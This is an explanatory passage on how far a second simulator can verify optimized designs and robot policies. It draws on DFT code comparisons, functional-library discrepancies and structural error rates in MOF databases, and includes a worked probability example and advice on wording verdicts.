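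Bosoni, Beal and colleagues (2023), in *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations*, extended the comparison to 960 crystals, ten structures for each of 96 elements. They first checked two exact codes against each other, then used the results to test nine faster approaches. The two exact codes use the same basic mathematical method, so they could share its errors. Agreement on these crystals is only weak evidence about a search that relaxes structures, because relaxation depends on the forces on atoms, and symmetry makes those forces zero in all 960 crystals.

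### Shared libraries and separate implementations

Programs with different names may share code. Lehtola and Marques (2023), in *Reproducibility of density functional approximations*, report that around 40 programs take their functionals from one library, Libxc, which they help develop. *Semi-Local Exchange-Correlation Approximations in Density Functional Theory* (2026) calls Libxc the de facto standard in computational chemistry and materials science. A mistake in one of the library's functionals would affect every program that uses that functional from Libxc.

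Conversely, separate implementations can disagree even when neither contains an error that matters to the design. Lehtola and Marques found different versions of several common functionals, including PBE, in different programs. In an extreme case, the original paper on the HSE functional gave one parameter as 0.15, but a coding error made the program use about 0.106 in one part of the formula and 0.189 in another. The faulty version became known as HSE03 and the corrected one as HSE06, but programs still use different values under those names.

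A tester should check that both programs use the same formula before treating a change in energy as evidence of an exploit. Lehtola and Marques recommend comparing total energies to a precision of about a millionth of a hartree (0.03 meV). Energy differences between materials are less sensitive to the formula, because its errors tend to cancel.

Comparing two programs that share Libxc is useful for testing everything except the library, and a comparison with a separately written functional also tests the library.

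### Wrong structures in materials databases

Even two separate codes will both give the wrong answer if they read the same faulty crystal structure. Metal–organic frameworks (MOFs) are porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms or clusters. Chemists screen thousands of them by computer for uses such as storing gas, but MOF databases contain many faulty structures.

White and colleagues, in *Alarming structural error rates in MOF databases used in data driven workflows* (2024), introduced MOSAEC, a program that estimates each metal atom's oxidation state (roughly its charge) and flags chemically impossible values. They applied it to 14 databases with more than 1.9 million structures and found errors in over 40% of the structures in most of the databases. MOSAEC was about 95% accurate on structures that people had checked by hand.

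Chung and Lah (2026), in *Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry*, report that White and colleagues also re-examined the top candidates from eight screening studies and found 52% of them chemically invalid. Their review gives examples of how the errors arise:

- X-ray diffraction barely detects hydrogen. In one structure, the hydrogen atoms of two water molecules were missing, which gave yttrium an impossible charge of 7+ instead of 3+.
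- Automated programs remove solvent from the pores before a simulation. In another structure, the program also removed positive ions that belonged there, so zinc appeared to have a charge of 3+ instead of 2+.

Removing such ions also leaves more empty space, which could make a simulated crystal appear to hold more gas. A second adsorption program or a run with finer settings would calculate much the same amount from the same file.

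The 52% error rate among top candidates may mostly reflect the error rate of the databases themselves, which was above 40% in most of them. If 40% of the structures in a database are invalid, about 40% of the top candidates will be invalid even when the errors have no effect on the score. The 52% therefore does not show that the screening favoured invalid structures. Someone deciding which MOF to make still faces about even odds that a top candidate has an impossible structure.

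Using a second database may not help either, because a surrogate and a simulator that use different databases can still share an error. Many hypothetical MOFs contain building blocks from experimental databases, so they inherit errors in the experimental structures. Chung and Lah warn that machine-learning models trained on invalid structures may predict favourable properties for those structures.

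The programs that check structures can overlap too. One neural network, SETC, uses oxidation states from MOSAEC as inputs, so it misses what MOSAEC misses. A tool that examines geometry, such as *MOFChecker*, adds more information because MOSAEC can miss distorted shapes. These tools also raise false alarms. For example, rule-based checks flagged Cu-BTC, a well-known MOF, because of its unusual metal sites.

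A structure that is flagged, or important enough to build, needs checking against the original paper and diffraction data, though even these may not show whether it is correct. For one nickel framework, Chung and Lah could not determine from the published information whether some hydrogen atoms were present or the pores contained unseen positive ions instead.

### What one pass is worth

A worked example shows how shared errors limit the value of a pass. Suppose 20% of optimized results are exploits. Of these, 70% are numerical exploits that the re-check can usually detect, and 30% rely on an error that the checking simulator shares. The re-check fails 90% of the numerical exploits, 5% of the shared-error exploits and 15% of the genuine results, which can fail because of fine tuning, porting errors or ordinary scatter. These rates are illustrative, and a team would have to estimate its own.

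For 1,000 results, the numbers that pass are:

| Results | Before any re-check | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical exploits | 140 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Shared-error exploits | 60 | 57 | 54 |
| Genuine results | 800 | 680 | 578 |
| Share that are exploits | 20% | 9.5% | 8.8% |

Passing one re-check lowers the probability of an exploit from 20% to 9.5%. Passing a second re-check of the same kind lowers it only to 8.8%, because 57 of the 71 exploits that passed the first rely on the shared error, and nearly all of those pass again.

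The first re-check removes most of the detectable exploits, so those that remain are more likely to pass the second. Of the 200 exploits, 71 (35.5%) pass the first re-check. If the two re-checks were independent, 35.5% of those 71 would also pass the second, leaving only about 25 exploits beside the 578 genuine results. That would be a share of 4.2%, half the true figure.

More re-checks of the same kind can even mislead. At these rates, a third pass would raise the probability of an exploit back to 9.5%, because shared-error exploits pass more often than genuine results. This assumes that genuine results fail at random and independently in each re-check. If every genuine result and every shared-error exploit that passed once also passed again, the probability after two passes would be 7.9%.

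The value of a pass depends most on what share of exploits are numerical. If 95% were, one pass would lower the probability that a design or policy is an exploit to 4.0%. If only 30% were, the probability would be 17.0%, so the re-check would hardly change the odds. A pass in a second simulator may therefore be worth little in a field with many faulty inputs, such as MOF screening.

A failure also does not prove that a result is an exploit. In the example, 249 results fail the first re-check, of which 129 (52%) are exploits and 120 are genuine, so the tester still has to find the cause of each failure.

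### Adding a different kind of evidence

After a result passes one re-check, the best next step is usually a test that can catch the errors the re-check missed. The next table compares three options, each applied to the 751 results that passed. The audit row assumes that half of the shared errors are wrong inputs, that the audit catches 90% of those, and that it wrongly rejects 5% of everything else.

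| Next test | Numerical exploits that fail | Shared-error exploits that fail | Genuine results that fail | Probability of an exploit after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second re-check of the same kind | 90% | 5% | 15% | 8.8% |
| Audit of the inputs | 5% | 47.5% | 5% | 6.3% |
| Physical measurement | 90% | 80% | 15% | 2.2% |

The audit catches almost no numerical exploits, but it is more useful here than another simulator and may take only an afternoon. The physical measurement is the most useful because it does not depend on the simulators' code, inputs or equations, but it loses this advantage if it does not cover the effect that produces the lead. For example, weighing a robot would not reveal a fault in its simulated contacts.

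The right test depends on which shared error is most likely:

- For shared code, use a program that does not call the same library, or a simple case with a known exact answer that triggers the same part of the code.
- For shared training data, use measurements or simulations that neither surrogate learned from.
- For wrong inputs, go back to the original source, or measure the mass, shape or composition of the real object.
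- For missing physics, ask a specialist what both simulators leave out, then use a solver or an experiment that includes it.
- For a loophole in the objective, watch the behaviour and use a second metric.

Checking results against a physical law, as with the radio-filtering surfaces, may also expose an error that two engines share. It does not detect wrong inputs, since a simulated robot with the wrong mass can still conserve energy.

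### Wording the verdict

Bosoni and colleagues ask researchers who publish DFT results to cite evidence for the precision of the implementation, and to state separately whether the functional is accurate enough for the problem. The same separation works for any re-check. The verdict should first say what the tester changed and how the result compared with the control, then name what stayed the same and give any other evidence about it. For a robot policy, it might read:

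"In MuJoCo, the policy kept 0.82 of its lead over the control, above the pass mark of 0.60 that we set beforehand. MuJoCo differs from the first engine in its contact equations, solver and integrator. Both engines used the same robot description, motor model and scoring code, which we have not compared with the real robot."

This wording tells the reader which exploits remain possible. A bare statement that the policy "passed sim-to-sim testing" does not. The table gives shorter versions for common results:

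| Result | Supported by the evidence | Claims too much |
|---|---|---|
| The lead stays constant as the time step shrinks | "Time-step error does not explain the lead" | "The simulation is accurate" |
| The lead remains in a second engine | "The lead does not depend on the first engine's contact solver" | "The policy will work on the robot" |
| A second DFT code gives the same energies | "The two codes agree on the PBE energies" | "The crystal is stable" |
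| The winner fails in a second engine and the control passes | "The policy depends on something that differs between the engines" | "The policy exploits a bug" |
| The winner and the control both fail | "The re-check is inconclusive" | "The policy is an exploit" |

Researchers should use "validated" only for comparisons with the real system, in line with the distinction between verification and validation. They can call a checking simulator "independent" of the search if the search never used it, but they should separately list any code, data and inputs that the simulators share.

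A verdict that includes a probability should state the assumptions behind it. In the worked example, "a 9.5% chance of an exploit" means little without the 20% starting estimate and the assumption that 30% of errors are shared. If the team has no basis for such estimates, it is better to leave the number out and list the kinds of exploit that nobody has tested for.
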